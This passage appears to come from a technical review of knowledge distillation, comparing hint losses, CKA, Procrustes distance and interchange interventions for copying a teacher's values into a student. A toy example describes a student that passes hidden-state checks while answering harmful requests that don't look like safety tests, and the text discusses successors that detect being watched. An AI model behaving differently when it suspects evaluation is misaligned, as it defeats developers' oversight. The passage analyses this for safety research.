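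The student can write anything it likes into these directions without changing the hint loss, and its later layers can read from them.

In a small version of this, the teacher's state is the single number v from the previous example. The student's state is a pair (v, u), where u is −1 if the conversation looks like a safety test and 1 if it doesn't. The projector keeps v and ignores u, so the hint loss is always zero. The student's later layers ignore v and answer whenever u = 1. Suppose all the harmful requests in the training data look like tests and none of the harmless ones do.

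| Request | v | u | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, looks like a test (in training) | −1 | −1 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless, looks ordinary (in training) | 1 | 1 | Answers | Answers |
| Harmful, looks ordinary (after training) | −1 | 1 | Refuses | Answers |
| Harmless, looks like a test (after training) | 1 | −1 | Answers | Refuses |

In training, the student matches its teacher's state and answers. After training, it still matches the state perfectly but helps with harmful requests that look ordinary. A developer who checked only whether the student recognised harm would find that it did. The example shows that the losses permit such a student, but not that training would be likely to produce one.

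A developer who uses an existing model to train a more capable successor is in this position. The successor is larger so that it can represent things its teacher can't, and the teacher's states provide no target for those new features. Some of them, such as a feature that detects more accurately when the model is being watched, could affect how the successor acts on the values it has copied. The smaller student in the earlier example lost a feature because it lacked room, and an evaluation on ordinary harmful requests would quickly reveal that loss. A successor that had the right feature but relied on another one might fail only in situations nobody had tested.

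The trainer could penalise all activity in the free directions, but that would remove the extra capacity the developer wanted from a larger model. The projector could instead predict the student's state from the teacher's, so that any student feature the teacher lacked would count as an error. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of Projectors in Knowledge Distillation*, found that putting the projector on the teacher's side was less effective, but they looked only at the accuracy of image classifiers.

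Aligning a better student with a worse teacher can also make the student perform worse. In *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026), researchers aligned four robot-control models with the features of one vision model. They had scored every model on how well its features reflected behaviour. Alignment raised task success for the two students that scored lower than the teacher and reduced it for the two that scored higher.

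### Procrustes distance

A stricter comparison might leave less room for these failures. Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation through Geometry-Aware Representational Alignment*, argue that a student should preserve the angles between its teacher's features, and that neither projected squared error nor CKA ensures this. They propose the Procrustes distance, which allows the trainer to rotate or reflect one set of vectors to fit the other, but not to stretch it:

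D = min over Q of ‖R_S Q − R_T‖

The rows of R_T and R_S are the teacher's and student's vectors for the same n features, and Q is a rotation or reflection. An equivalent formula handles networks of unequal width:

D² = tr(K_T) + tr(K_S) − 2 ‖R_Sᵀ R_T‖_*

The matrices K_T = R_T R_Tᵀ and K_S = R_S R_Sᵀ contain the inner products between every pair of features. We write tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and ‖·‖_* for the sum of its singular values.

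Their theorems assume that each feature has one fixed direction, that all vectors have length 1 and a mean of zero, and that the teacher is wider than the student. A perfect match is possible only if the teacher's features also fit into the number of dimensions the student has. Under these assumptions, they prove that the Procrustes distance is zero exactly when K_T = K_S, meaning that all the angles agree.

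A low matching loss through a linear projector guarantees that the student shares the teacher's geometry only if the projector preserves lengths and angles. Suppose the teacher represents honesty and bluntness by the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. The student represents them by (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1), which are less than six degrees apart. A projector with weights as large as 10 can map the student's vectors exactly onto the teacher's, so the loss is zero. But pushing the student's activations towards honesty would make it blunter by almost as much. This distortion might matter more for adjusting the student after training than for its accuracy.

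Their theorem about CKA is less convincing. It starts from a student that matches its teacher perfectly and, for any ε between 0 and 1, constructs a different teacher with the inner products

K̃_T = (1 − ε) K_T + ε J

where J is a table of ones. The CKA loss, 1 − CKA, is then at most ε, while the difference between the two tables of inner products is ε ‖K_T − J‖, which can grow in proportion to the number of features. (The theorem as printed has √ε, but the algebra in the proof gives ε.) However, the new teacher differs from the old one only in that all its vectors are slightly shorter and share a common offset. CKA normally subtracts the mean and ignores overall scale, so it is meant to disregard exactly these changes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) contains a lemma in the other direction: when centred CKA is close enough to 1, the Procrustes error must be low too, once one has chosen the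 best overall scale.

The two measures treat small features differently. Cloos and colleagues calculated that when random noise replaces one feature, CKA falls roughly in proportion to the square of that feature's variance, while the cosine of the Procrustes angle falls in proportion to the variance itself. If two features have variances of 100 and 1, replacing the smaller one lowers CKA by 0.0001 and the Procrustes cosine by 0.01. In their tests, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse.

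Even so, training the smaller student on Procrustes distance would also discard the value feature. The squared distance is 1 for s = t and 100 for s = v, the same as the errors left by the projector.

The Procrustes distance constrains a larger student more, because a feature that the teacher lacks changes the inner products and raises the distance. But a new feature with little variance raises it only slightly, and one that always coincides with a copied feature in training may not raise it at all. In the safety-test example, suppose the student divides both of its numbers by √2. Its states in training are then (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71), which are exactly as far apart as the teacher's 1 and −1. The Procrustes distance is zero, and the student can still act on u alone. No comparison of activations on the training inputs can distinguish two features that never differ on those inputs.

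Bhattarai and colleagues tested the geometry on artificial vectors. They generated 22,026 random vectors with 1,000 dimensions, all nearly at right angles to one another, with no inner product likely to exceed 0.2. They randomly projected these into 500 dimensions to get student vectors, adjusted the student vectors to minimise one loss at a time, and estimated how many remained nearly at right angles. The most did so when the loss was Procrustes distance or a direct comparison of inner products. Under CKA the number fell considerably even though the loss was close to zero, and the linear projector gave noisy, poor results. The theorems don't cover this test, because so many random vectors span all 1,000 dimensions and a student with 500 cannot match them exactly. The test also involved no network, so it can't show whether losing the near-right angles would affect a model's behaviour.

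On real tasks, Procrustes distance did not always work better than CKA as the measure for matching hidden states. When a 24-layer BERT was distilled into a much smaller one with a match at a single layer, the student scored 54.97 on a test of grammatical judgement with Procrustes distance and 52.04 with CKA. Labels and output distillation without any matching gave 51.52. With output distillation but no labels, the student scored 51.03 with Procrustes distance and 52.03 with CKA. In a test of instruction-following, a model with 13 billion parameters was distilled into one with 1.3 billion. Procrustes distance beat published results for output distillation by 0.3 to 2.1 points, but its advantage over CKA was at most 0.11. Most of the benefit in that test therefore came from matching hidden states at all, and little from the choice of measure.

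One paper describes the results of matching only a hidden layer as "disastrous". The grammar score fell to 11.94 with Procrustes distance and 10.66 with CKA. We would expect this if the loss shapes the student's representation but does not teach the student to turn it into an answer.

### What projectors do

Chen and colleagues found that a flexible projector can help even when the two networks have the same width and don't need one, although the geometric argument makes it look like a weakness. When they distilled a large image classifier into a small one on CIFAR-100, the student's accuracy was 73.66% with direct matching, 75.14% with a projector, and 76.08% with the average of three projectors. For a second pair of networks, a single projector made almost no difference (73.76% and 73.84%), and three raised the accuracy to 74.35%.

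Their explanation is that without a projector, the same features have to both classify images and reproduce the teacher's numbers. A projector takes over part of the imitation, so the student's features can specialise in the task. Surprisingly, the students with projectors also ended up with higher CKA similarity to their teachers. This is consistent with the theorem about projectors, which concerns what a zero loss would permit. A student with limited capacity doesn't reach zero, and a looser target may bring it closer to the teacher's geometry than a strict one it can't meet.

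A projector can be too deep. Four-layer projectors lowered accuracy to 74.30% in the first pair and 72.73% in the second, worse than using no projector at all. Chen and colleagues suspect that a deep projector overfits the teacher's features.

They also found that projectors affected a trait that the loss doesn't measure. The teachers were overconfident, meaning that they assigned higher probabilities to their answers than their accuracy justified. Students that matched the teacher's features directly were only slightly less overconfident, while students with a projector were much less so. If we consider calibration somewhat related to honesty, then the students with a projector were better models, even though they copied the teacher less faithfully. But this improvement was luck, because nobody had chosen which trait the students wouldn't copy.

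In both of these pairs, the student was as wide as its teacher, and Pham and colleagues designed their projector for language models assuming that the student is usually narrower. A projector leaves the most freedom when the student is wider than its teacher, and neither case provides much evidence about that situation.

### Comparing features by their effects

Another response is to compare how the features affect the network's output. Liu, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Consistent Feature Distillation*, illustrate the idea with a network whose later part computes m₁⁴ + 5m₂² from two hidden numbers. If the teacher's state is (4, 4), its output is 336. The states (3, 4) and (4, 3) are equally far from the teacher's, so a squared-error loss is the same for both. But their outputs are 161 and 301, so the output error is five times as large for (3, 4).

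The same thing happens in trained networks. Liu and colleagues moved the hidden states of an image classifier by a fixed distance in various directions. Its accuracy fell by 24 percentage points when they always chose the most damaging of 512 random directions, and by 11 points when they chose the least damaging.

Their method passes the projected student state through the rest of the teacher and compares the results with what the teacher's own state produces there:

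L_func = Σ_l d(F_l(h_T), F_l(P h_S))

F_l stands for the teacher's layers from the matched one up to layer l. The distance d is squared error at hidden layers and KL divergence at the final output. A further term applies the same idea in the opposite direction. A second learned map converts the teacher's state into the student's format, the student's later layers process it, and the term penalises any difference between the resulting output and the teacher's.

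In one test on CIFAR-100, a student reached 75.42% accuracy with labels and output distillation. Matching the hidden states raised this to 76.49%, matching only their effects raised it to 77.35%, and doing both raised it to 78.18%. For another student, the two kinds of matching gave similar accuracy on their own (75.89% and 75.93%), and combining them again gave the best result, 76.62%.

This method solves the problem of the smaller student, at least in principle, but not that of the larger one. If the smaller student drops the value feature, the teacher's later layers make the wrong decision from the projected state, and the loss is large. The larger student's projected state equals the teacher's, so the teacher's later layers give the right answer whatever the student's own layers would have done. The term in the opposite direction can also be zero, because the learned map can write v into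 the position the student uses for u. The student's later layers then refuse harmful requests correctly, using information they would not receive in normal operation.

Saadi and Wang (2026), in *What Should Feature Distillation Transfer in LLMs?*, go further and argue that a representation matters only through its effect on the model's output. For each coordinate i of the teacher's state, they measure how strongly the output responds to a small change, averaged over the training data:

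G_i = average of |∂f/∂h_i|

One method scores the teacher's coordinates by importance, keeps as many of the highest-scoring ones as the student has dimensions, and trains each student coordinate to correlate with one of them, which removes the need for a projector. On three language tasks, deleting up to half of the teacher's coordinates, starting with the least important, had little or no effect on performance, while deleting the most important ones soon ruined it.

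Selecting coordinates by their effect scored highest in both experiments. When a BART summarisation model was distilled into a much smaller one, this method scored 30.45 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries, compared with 29.20 for CKA, 27.40 for output distillation and 26.70 for a linear projector. With Llama models on instruction-following, the average scores were 25.77 for this method, 25.44 for the projector and 24.17 for CKA. The projector therefore came last on summarisation but a close second on instruction-following.

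In the example of the smaller student, this method would select v, because the teacher's decision doesn't respond to t. For values in general, the method's weakness is that it averages effects across requests. Suppose a coordinate has an effect of 10 on one request in a thousand and none on the rest. Its average is 0.01, so it ranks below a coordinate that has an effect of 0.1 on every request. A disposition that matters only in rare and serious cases could therefore be among the first things the method drops. The trainer could gain some control over what the student copies by computing the averages on prompts chosen to bring out the disposition, but would need to know in advance which prompts those are.

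### Present, used, and used in the same way

A feature is present in a student if one can read it off the student's activations. A projector loss can establish only this, and researchers who study representations often check only this for practical reasons. Lampinen and colleagues, for instance, count a feature as represented if its value predicts some of the activations, and in some cases they test separately whether the network relies on it.

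A student uses a feature if changing only that feature inside the network changes what the student does. An interchange intervention can test this by replacing part of the network's state with the corresponding part from a run on another input. Reading activations can't show it. In the example with the safety tests, changing u would reverse the student's answer, while changing v wouldn't affect it.

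Two models can also use the same feature for opposite purposes. Suppose both teacher and student represent whether the user has made a mistake. An honest teacher uses this to decide when to correct the user, but a sycophantic student could use it to decide when to offer reassurance. Changing the feature would alter the answers of both models, so a test would have to make the same change in each and compare the answers, in enough different situations to show whether the teacher and student respond alike.

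## Whether matching internals makes a better or a closer copy

A student can be good at a task without resembling its teacher. Suppose a teacher answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Student A is the better model, with 85 correct answers, but it gives the same answer as the teacher on only 75 questions. Student B answers 78 correctly but is the closer copy, because it gives the teacher's answer on 96 questions, including 18 of the 20 the teacher got wrong.

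Compression studies usually report only scores, because their aim is a small model that works. A high score is weak evidence that the student has taken on the teacher's dispositions. If a student outscores its teacher, as the FitNets student did, the two must give different answers on some inputs.

### Scores against a well-tuned baseline

Guigon and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran the most carefully controlled comparison of scores. They pretrained a Gemma 3 teacher with 3.4 billion parameters, then trained students with 123 million and 735 million parameters from random weights. The smaller student saw up to 108 billion tokens of English web text and the larger one up to 168 billion. They compared four methods:

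- next-token prediction without a teacher
- output distillation
- a joint method, which adds a hidden-state loss to output distillation
- a staged method, which spends the first 1% to 5% of the computation on matching hidden states and the rest on output distillation

All four methods had the same computing budget. Guigon and colleagues tried three learning rates for each method. For methods with a teacher, they combined each learning rate with two temperatures and two weights for the teacher's outputs. This came to 126 training runs.

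The table shows results for the 735-million-parameter student at each method's best settings. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out text. The last five rows are error rates on tests of reasoning and language understanding. Lower is better in every row.

| | Teacher | No teacher | Output distillation | Joint | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 web text (log-perplexity) | 2.397 | 2.639 | 2.609 | 2.608 | 2.607 |
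| Wikipedia text (log-perplexity) | 2.203 | 2.453 | 2.406 | 2.438 | 2.422 |
| HellaSwag | 31.9% | 44.0% | 42.8% | 43.0% | 42.6% |
| PIQA | 22.5% | 26.1% | 25.6% | 25.1% | 26.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 33.9% | 41.6% | 40.2% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
| WinoGrande | 36.5% | 42.3% | 40.7% | 40.5% | 40.4% |
| LAMBADA | 37.7% | 44.5% | 42.3% | 42.5% | 42.8% |

On C4, which is the kind of text the students trained on, output distillation lowered the loss by 0.030 compared with training without a teacher. Matching hidden states lowered it by another 0.002 at most, and the student's loss was still 0.21 higher than its teacher's. Of the other six tests, output distillation was best on three, the staged method on two and the joint method on one. For the 123-million-parameter student, the C4 losses were 3.005 for both output distillation and the joint method and 3.000 for the staged method, and the methods again split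 the other tests.

Small differences on these tests mean little. One staged run had the same settings as the one in the table but used 4% of its computation for the first stage instead of 1%. Its C4 loss was 0.001 higher, yet it had a lower error rate than output distillation on all five question tests. A researcher who picked that run could report a consistent gain. But an output distillation run with a higher weight on the teacher's outputs did even better on HellaSwag and LAMBADA.

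The staged method's advantage on C4 is small but consistent. Of the 48 staged runs, 44 had a lower loss than the output distillation run with the same settings, three tied and one was higher. The gain was largest where output distillation did badly. For the larger student, the staged method lowered the loss by 0.023 at the worst settings and 0.002 at the best. Guigon and colleagues suggest that early matching gives the student a head start without changing what it can eventually learn. Tuning mattered much more. With the other settings fixed, raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0016 lowered output distillation's loss from 2.730 to 2.609.

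The joint method never differed from output distillation by more than 0.004 on C4, and its hidden-state term may have been too weak to have an effect. The published formula scales both states to length 1 and averages the squared difference over 2,560 numbers. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so this average can't exceed 4/2,560, or about 0.0016. The largest weight on the term was 0.1, so the weighted term would be more than a thousand times smaller than the ordinary next-token loss. If the code instead scales each state so that its mean squared entry is 1, the weighted term could be as large as 0.4 and this objection doesn't apply. The staged method avoids the problem because its first stage has no other loss.

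Guigon and colleagues offer four reasons why earlier papers found larger gains:

- Most of those papers gave each method the same number of tokens, and some kinds of matching need more computation per token.
- Most studied BERT-like encoders or encoder-decoder models, often in training for a specific task. Pretraining had already shaped these models' representations, so the student had a well-defined target.
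- Researchers who propose a new method rarely tune the output distillation baseline as carefully.
- Methods designed for image networks with a few million parameters may need substantial redesign to work in much larger transformers.

Their own test was also limited, because it used one teacher and one teacher layer, and they lacked the resources to repeat runs with different random seeds.

### Where matching does raise scores

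Dasgupta and Cohn found much larger gains with CKA, the measure of how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. They distilled BART (440 million parameters), mBART (610 million) and Flan-T5 (3 billion), which are all encoder-decoder models. The scores below measure word overlap with a reference summary or translation, so higher is better.

| Student | Task | Outputs only | With linear projector | With CKA |
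|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, 80M | News summaries | 15.1 | 14.8 | 16.8 |
| BART, 239M | News summaries | 19.0 | 19.2 | 19.5 |
| mBART, 122M | English to Romanian | 8.8 | 8.0 | 18.7 |
| mBART, 300M | English to Romanian | 23.6 | 24.6 | 26.3 |
| Flan-T5, 145M | English to Spanish | 25.3 | Did not converge | 27.2 |
| Flan-T5, 780M | English to Spanish | 30.6 | Did not converge | 31.8 |

CKA helped every student, and the smallest ones most. Some of Guigon and colleagues' criticisms apply here. Dasgupta and Cohn used the same hyperparameters for all methods and added the losses without weights. That may have put the linear projector at a disadvantage, because its squared error has no upper limit and could have outweighed the output loss, while a CKA loss can't exceed 1.

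The training was also short. The mBART students were pretrained on a million text samples of up to 512 tokens each, or at most 512 million tokens. The larger Gemma student was trained on over 300 times as many. If matching mainly provides a head start, its effect should be greatest when training stops early.

Scores don't measure how closely a student matches its teacher, because a student can outscore its teacher. One of these students, the 300-million-parameter mBART model, scored 42.3 on English-to-French translation, while its teacher scored 40.0. Dasgupta and Cohn attribute the higher score to extra training data from another corpus.

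A more recent language model also benefited from matching. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, on half of HellaSwag and used it as the teacher. They built students of 9, 18 and 24 layers by copying layers from it, then trained them on the same half. The other half served as the test:

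| Student | Fine-tuning without a teacher | Outputs only | Outputs and hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 layers | 29.5% | 33.8% | 36.2% |
| 18 layers | 43.0% | 52.2% | 55.1% |
| 24 layers | 57.2% | 62.8% | 64.8% |

These figures are accuracies, and guessing would score 25%. Matching hidden states raised each student's accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points. The experiment is a short demonstration in a paper about software for recording activations. It gives one figure per student, with no estimate of how much repeated runs would vary, so it is weaker evidence than the Gemma study. Still, students of all three sizes improved on a test where the Gemma students gained almost nothing.

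### Starting from the teacher's weights

The results might differ because the Qwen students started with layers copied from their teacher, while the Gemma students started from random weights. Copied layers already read and write hidden states in the teacher's coordinates, so the targets may be easier for the student to use. But most of Dasgupta and Cohn's students also started from random weights, because they were too narrow to inherit the teacher's, and they gained the most.

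Yu, Wen and Mou (2025) tested this directly in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*. They trained three-layer students from 12-layer teachers (encoder-decoder students had three layers in each part). Some students started with random weights and others with the weights of the corresponding teacher layers, and each kind was trained with and without a hidden-state loss. The table shows three of their six tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), turning data into text (DART) and translating English into Romanian.

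| Starting weights | Training | MNLI (accuracy) | DART (BLEU) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Outputs only | 63.2 | 38.8 | 8.0 |
| Random | Outputs and hidden states | 72.5 | 32.6 | 18.1 |
| Copied | Outputs only | 77.4 | 46.3 | 22.4 |
| Copied | Outputs and hidden states | 79.7 | 47.9 | 22.7 |

On MNLI, matching added 9.3 points when the student started from random weights and 2.3 when it started from copied weights. Matching helped the randomly started students more on five of the six tasks, so copied weights don't explain why the Qwen students gained and the Gemma students didn't. If anything, copying the weights gives the student much of what matching would otherwise provide, since copying alone added 14.2 points on MNLI.

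A better explanation is that matching helps most when the student would otherwise be poorly trained. This fits the large gains for Dasgupta and Cohn's smallest students, for the randomly started students here, and for the Gemma runs with bad settings. The exception is DART, where matching lowered the randomly started student's score by 6.1 points, which Yu, Wen and Mou suspect was due to overfitting.

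They also tested whether it matters which layers the trainer pairs. Besides the usual pairing in order, they matched the student's layers to the teacher's in reverse order, in random order, and all to the teacher's middle layer. When the student started with copied weights, the four pairings scored between 79.2 and 79.7 on MNLI. When it started from random weights, they ranged from 69.3 for the reverse order to 74.0 for the middle layer, and even the reverse order scored 6.1 points higher than no matching. *DistillLens* (2026) matches the predictions that a model's output step would make from its hidden states. It also reports gains for every choice of layers it tested, although layers spread across the network worked better than consecutive ones.

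Yu, Wen and Mou explain this result geometrically. From the student's state, the teacher's layers mostly lie in roughly the same direction, so the loss pulls in a similar direction whichever layer the student is trained to match.

This result makes a higher score weaker evidence of faithful copying. The loss trains the reversed student's lowest layer to resemble one of the teacher's upper layers, so the student can't be following the teacher's computation step by step, yet it still gets most of the benefit. Someone who wants to copy a disposition may still have to choose layers carefully. In the TinyBERT experiments by Jiao and colleagues, the choice of layers mattered most for judging grammar. Yu, Wen and Mou left that test out of their summary of those results because its scores are so sensitive.

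### Agreement with the teacher

Measuring closeness requires a control, because two accurate models often agree even if neither has learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independent models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 70%. For each student, they therefore trained a control student the same way from an independent teacher. When they distilled ensembles of image classifiers, the control often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as the real student did. Most of the real student's agreement with its teacher seemed to come from both being right.

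They also tried to bring some students closer to the teacher by giving them the same random starting weights. These students' hidden layers ended up slightly more similar to the teacher's than those of students with unrelated starting weights. CKA rose from 0.939 to 0.951 in the first third of the network, and by 0.012 and 0.005 in the other two thirds. Agreement with the teacher on test images didn't improve, at 77.1% compared with 77.2%. The differences in CKA are smaller than the variation between runs, so this is only weak evidence that making internals more similar can leave behaviour unchanged.

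Starting near the teacher's finished weights had a dramatic effect. Stanton and colleagues mixed the teacher's final weights with random ones:

θ_student = λ · θ_teacher + (1 − λ) · θ_random

With λ at 0.25 or below, training led to a different and worse solution, and the student disagreed with its teacher on many of the training images. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. No other tested change to the training of these networks raised agreement nearly as high. The method works only if the two models have the same shape, which rules it out for most compression and for training any larger successor.

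Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, tested agreement on a much larger scale, using over 4,000 image, audio and text models. In their main experiments the student had the same design and random starting weights as the teacher, so it could in principle become an exact copy. They compared it with two controls, one trained independently on the labels with the data in a different order, and one distilled from a fake teacher that gave every answer the same probability. They counted the teacher's function as transferred only if the distilled student resembled the teacher significantly more than both controls did on most of their measures.

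The results for image classifiers on TinyImageNet depended heavily on the teacher. One teacher had learned its training images almost perfectly. Its distilled student disagreed with it on 15.1% of test images and the independent control on 15.3%, so distillation had transferred almost nothing specific to that teacher. Another teacher had trained on randomly distorted images and made more errors in training. Its distilled student disagreed with it on 13.6% of test images, compared with 19.6% for the independent control. A plausible reason is that the outputs of a teacher that has memorised its training labels add little to those labels, whereas the outputs of a less certain teacher contain more information specific to that teacher.

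The most accurate student and the closest copy were again different models. When the teacher was trained on distorted images, the closest copy was 64.2% accurate, while the most accurate student reached 65.7%. That student had learned from the fake teacher, which contained no information, and it disagreed with the real teacher on 24.0% of images. Distillation from a uniform distribution is equivalent to label smoothing, a standard technique that stops a model from becoming too confident. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that part of distillation's benefit comes from this kind of regularisation rather than from the teacher's knowledge.

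When distillation did transfer something specific, it increased agreement with the teacher more on the teacher's mistakes than on its correct answers. In the same experiment, agreement rose by about 12 percentage points on images the teacher had got wrong, while the overall figures imply a rise of only 2 or 3 points on images it had got right. Mason-Williams and colleagues see this as a safety concern. The difference is partly to be expected, because an independent model already gets most of the teacher's correct images right, which leaves less room for improvement. The mistakes are also the best evidence of copying, since two models rarely make the same mistake independently. A student is likewise unlikely to acquire its teacher's unusual dispositions just by becoming competent, so researchers measuring faithful transfer should look at those dispositions first.

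Few studies measure student-teacher agreement both with and without a hint loss. The most direct comparison is in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026), where a language model with 896 numbers in its hidden state learned from one with 1,536. Output distillation alone reproduced the teacher's predictions. Also training the student to match the teacher's hidden states, through a learned map between the two widths, changed the result by no more than noise. When the student was trained only to match hidden states through that map, its agreement with the teacher's top prediction was close to chance and its perplexity rose to around 100,000.

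*The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) reports a similar collapse. With Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher, a student trained only to match hidden states had a perplexity of 83,248, even though its training loss had fallen. Students that learned from the teacher's outputs had a perplexity of about 18. This is the problem from the earlier theoretical example, in which a perfect hint loss left the student's later layers unconstrained.

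Dasgupta and Cohn also measured closeness in their experiments with BERT. At all four sizes, students trained with CKA had output probabilities closer to the teacher's on held-out text than students trained with a linear projector. This suggests the choice of hint can affect fidelity. But the comparison has no student trained without a hint, so it can't show whether CKA brought students closer than output distillation alone. The study by Mason-Williams and colleagues includes variants that match hidden feature maps, and its general conclusion is still that distillation transfers less of the teacher's function than people assume.

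A stricter test of closeness is whether the two models' parts are interchangeable. *Boomerang Distillation Enables Zero-Shot Model Size Interpolation* (2025) makes students by dropping every other layer from a teacher such as Qwen3-4B and training what remains by distillation. It then replaces student layers, one at a time, with the corresponding blocks of teacher layers to produce models of intermediate size without further training. This can work only if the teacher's layers can use the states that the student's layers produce. Such compatibility could help a trainer reuse tools made for the teacher, but it has been easiest to achieve in students that started from the teacher's own layers.

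None of these experiments trained a larger student to match a smaller teacher's hidden states, as a developer training a successor might. The closest evidence comes from students trained on their teachers' outputs. Stanton and colleagues found that increasing the student's capacity had very little effect on its agreement with a teacher ensemble. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that a student's bias towards copying its teacher's mistakes can increase with the student's capacity. A larger student might therefore copy more of its teacher's faults without being closer to it overall. Both findings come from small networks.

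### What laboratories use and what it costs to store

Guigon and colleagues cite the technical reports for Qwen3, Gemini 2.5, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that major laboratories have widely adopted distillation, but note that the details often remain secret. They say companies commonly store only the teacher's highest logits for each token, typically 128. These can be used to train a student on the teacher's outputs, but not to match its hidden layers. One exception is a 2024 project by Muralidharan and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia, which, according to Dasgupta and Cohn, matched hidden states through a linear projection when compressing language models.

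One reason to prefer outputs to internal states is that they can take less storage. At 2 bytes per number, one of the Gemma teacher's 2,560-number states takes 5,120 bytes. Each stored logit takes 4 bytes, 2 for its value and 2 to identify its token, which is enough for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The 128 logits therefore take 512 bytes. The table scales these figures to 150 billion tokens, about the size of the English C4 dataset.

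| Stored for each token | Bytes per token | Total for 150 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 128 highest logits, with indices | 512 | 77 terabytes |
| Hidden state at one layer | 5,120 | 768 terabytes |
| All 32,000 logits | 64,000 | 9,600 terabytes |
| Hidden states at all 34 layers | 174,080 | 26,112 terabytes |

Matching one layer requires ten times as much storage as the usual logits, in addition to the storage for the logits. Matching every layer would require 340 times as much. A trainer who wants to transfer a disposition but doesn't know which layer contains it would have to store several layers or run the teacher again for each attempt.

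Running the teacher during training avoids the storage but uses more computation. Guigon and colleagues use the standard estimate that a forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and a training step about 6. Training the 735-million-parameter student therefore takes about 4.4 billion operations per token, and running the 3.4-billion-parameter teacher would add 6.8 billion. This would more than double the computation for every run.

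Recording the states now takes comparatively little extra time. Software by Yu, Xiong and colleagues slowed a model by 0.4% to 6.8% when it captured seven internal signals per layer, whereas the standard method in PyTorch slowed it by 34% to 60%. A laboratory could run the teacher once and use the saved states for many students, if it had enough storage.

Saved hidden states are also useful for output distillation, because a model's final hidden state and its output layer are enough to recalculate all the logits exactly. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* uses this to save space. For Qwen3-8B, the final state takes 8,192 bytes per token, 1/37 of the space needed for the full set of 151,936 logits. A laboratory that adopted this method would already have the data to match the last layer, but it would have to store any middle layers separately.

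## Whether a chosen mechanism can be copied

A student can closely resemble its teacher on average and still lack one of its mechanisms. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared GPT-2, which has 12 layers, with its six-layer student DistilGPT-2. CKA between matched layers averaged 0.92. But given a text like "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to", GPT-2 ranked the correct name above the other 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. GPT-2 solves this task with a known circuit, a small group of components that carry out one computation. Most of the circuit's attention heads are in the upper half of the network, and no head in the student had come to serve the function of picking out the correct name.

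Another circuit, which completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, survived distillation. DistilGPT-2 did this correctly 87.3% of the time, compared with 94.0% for GPT-2, and a head in its layer 4 had nearly the same attention pattern as a head in the teacher's layer 9. Ordinary distillation can therefore keep one mechanism and lose another, and an average similarity score doesn't show which mechanisms were kept.

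A trainer who cares about one mechanism could train the student to copy it. That requires a test of whether two models share a mechanism, and a loss based on that test.

### Swapping a value between two runs

An interchange intervention can test whether the student and teacher share a mechanism. The experimenter runs each model on one input, the source, and records an internal value. They then run each model on a second input, the base, but replace the corresponding value with the recorded one. If the two models share the mechanism, the swap should change both outputs in the same way.

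Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a small example in which a simple program plays the part of the teacher. The program stores its two inputs as V₁ and V₂ and outputs "true" if both are 1. The student is a network with two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂
Output: true if h₁ + h₂ > 1

The network is right on all four possible inputs. The sum is 1.05 for (1, 1) and at most 0.55 for the others. Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source:

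1. On the source, the program has V₁ = 1 and the network has h₁ = 0.45.
2. On the base, the program has V₂ = 1 and the network has h₂ = 0.5. Both models output "false".
3. The experimenter runs the base again with the source's values of V₁ and h₁. The program now has two 1s and outputs "true". The network's sum is 0.95, so it still outputs "false".

The network gives the same answers as the program, but each hidden unit, which should depend on only one input, also depends slightly on the other. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two values to swap, which makes 32 possible swaps. The network fails six of them, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%.

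Interchange intervention training, which the same group first described in 2021, turns the test into a loss:

L = Σ_(b,s) ℓ(C(b; V ← V(s)), N(b; h ← h(s)))

C is the program, N is the network, b and s are the base and source, and the arrows mark the swap. The function ℓ measures how far the network's output is from the program's. In the example, a single training step on one failed swap made all 32 swaps come out right.

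Unlike a hint loss, this loss also trains the layers after the matched one, because the swapped value has to produce the right output. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the program correctly describes what the aligned part of the network does. Real networks have too many input pairs to check them all, so researchers test a sample. *PLOT* (2026) notes that a high score supports the match only on the pairs tested.

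A larger experiment used images of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The test images had digits in positions where they never appeared during training. An ordinary network got 99.1% of the training images right and none of the test images. Interchange training raised the test score to 93.9%. Training the network so that a linear classifier could read each digit from its hidden layer left the score at 0%, so making the digits readable did not help the network handle the new positions.

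This success relied on the experimenters' knowledge of the task. They also swapped values between positions in the grid, and without those swaps the test score was 0.09%. Cutting up and recombining the images themselves gave 90.9%, which was nearly as good. In a separate test on pairs of sentences, recombined inputs produced perfect answers but very low interchange accuracy.

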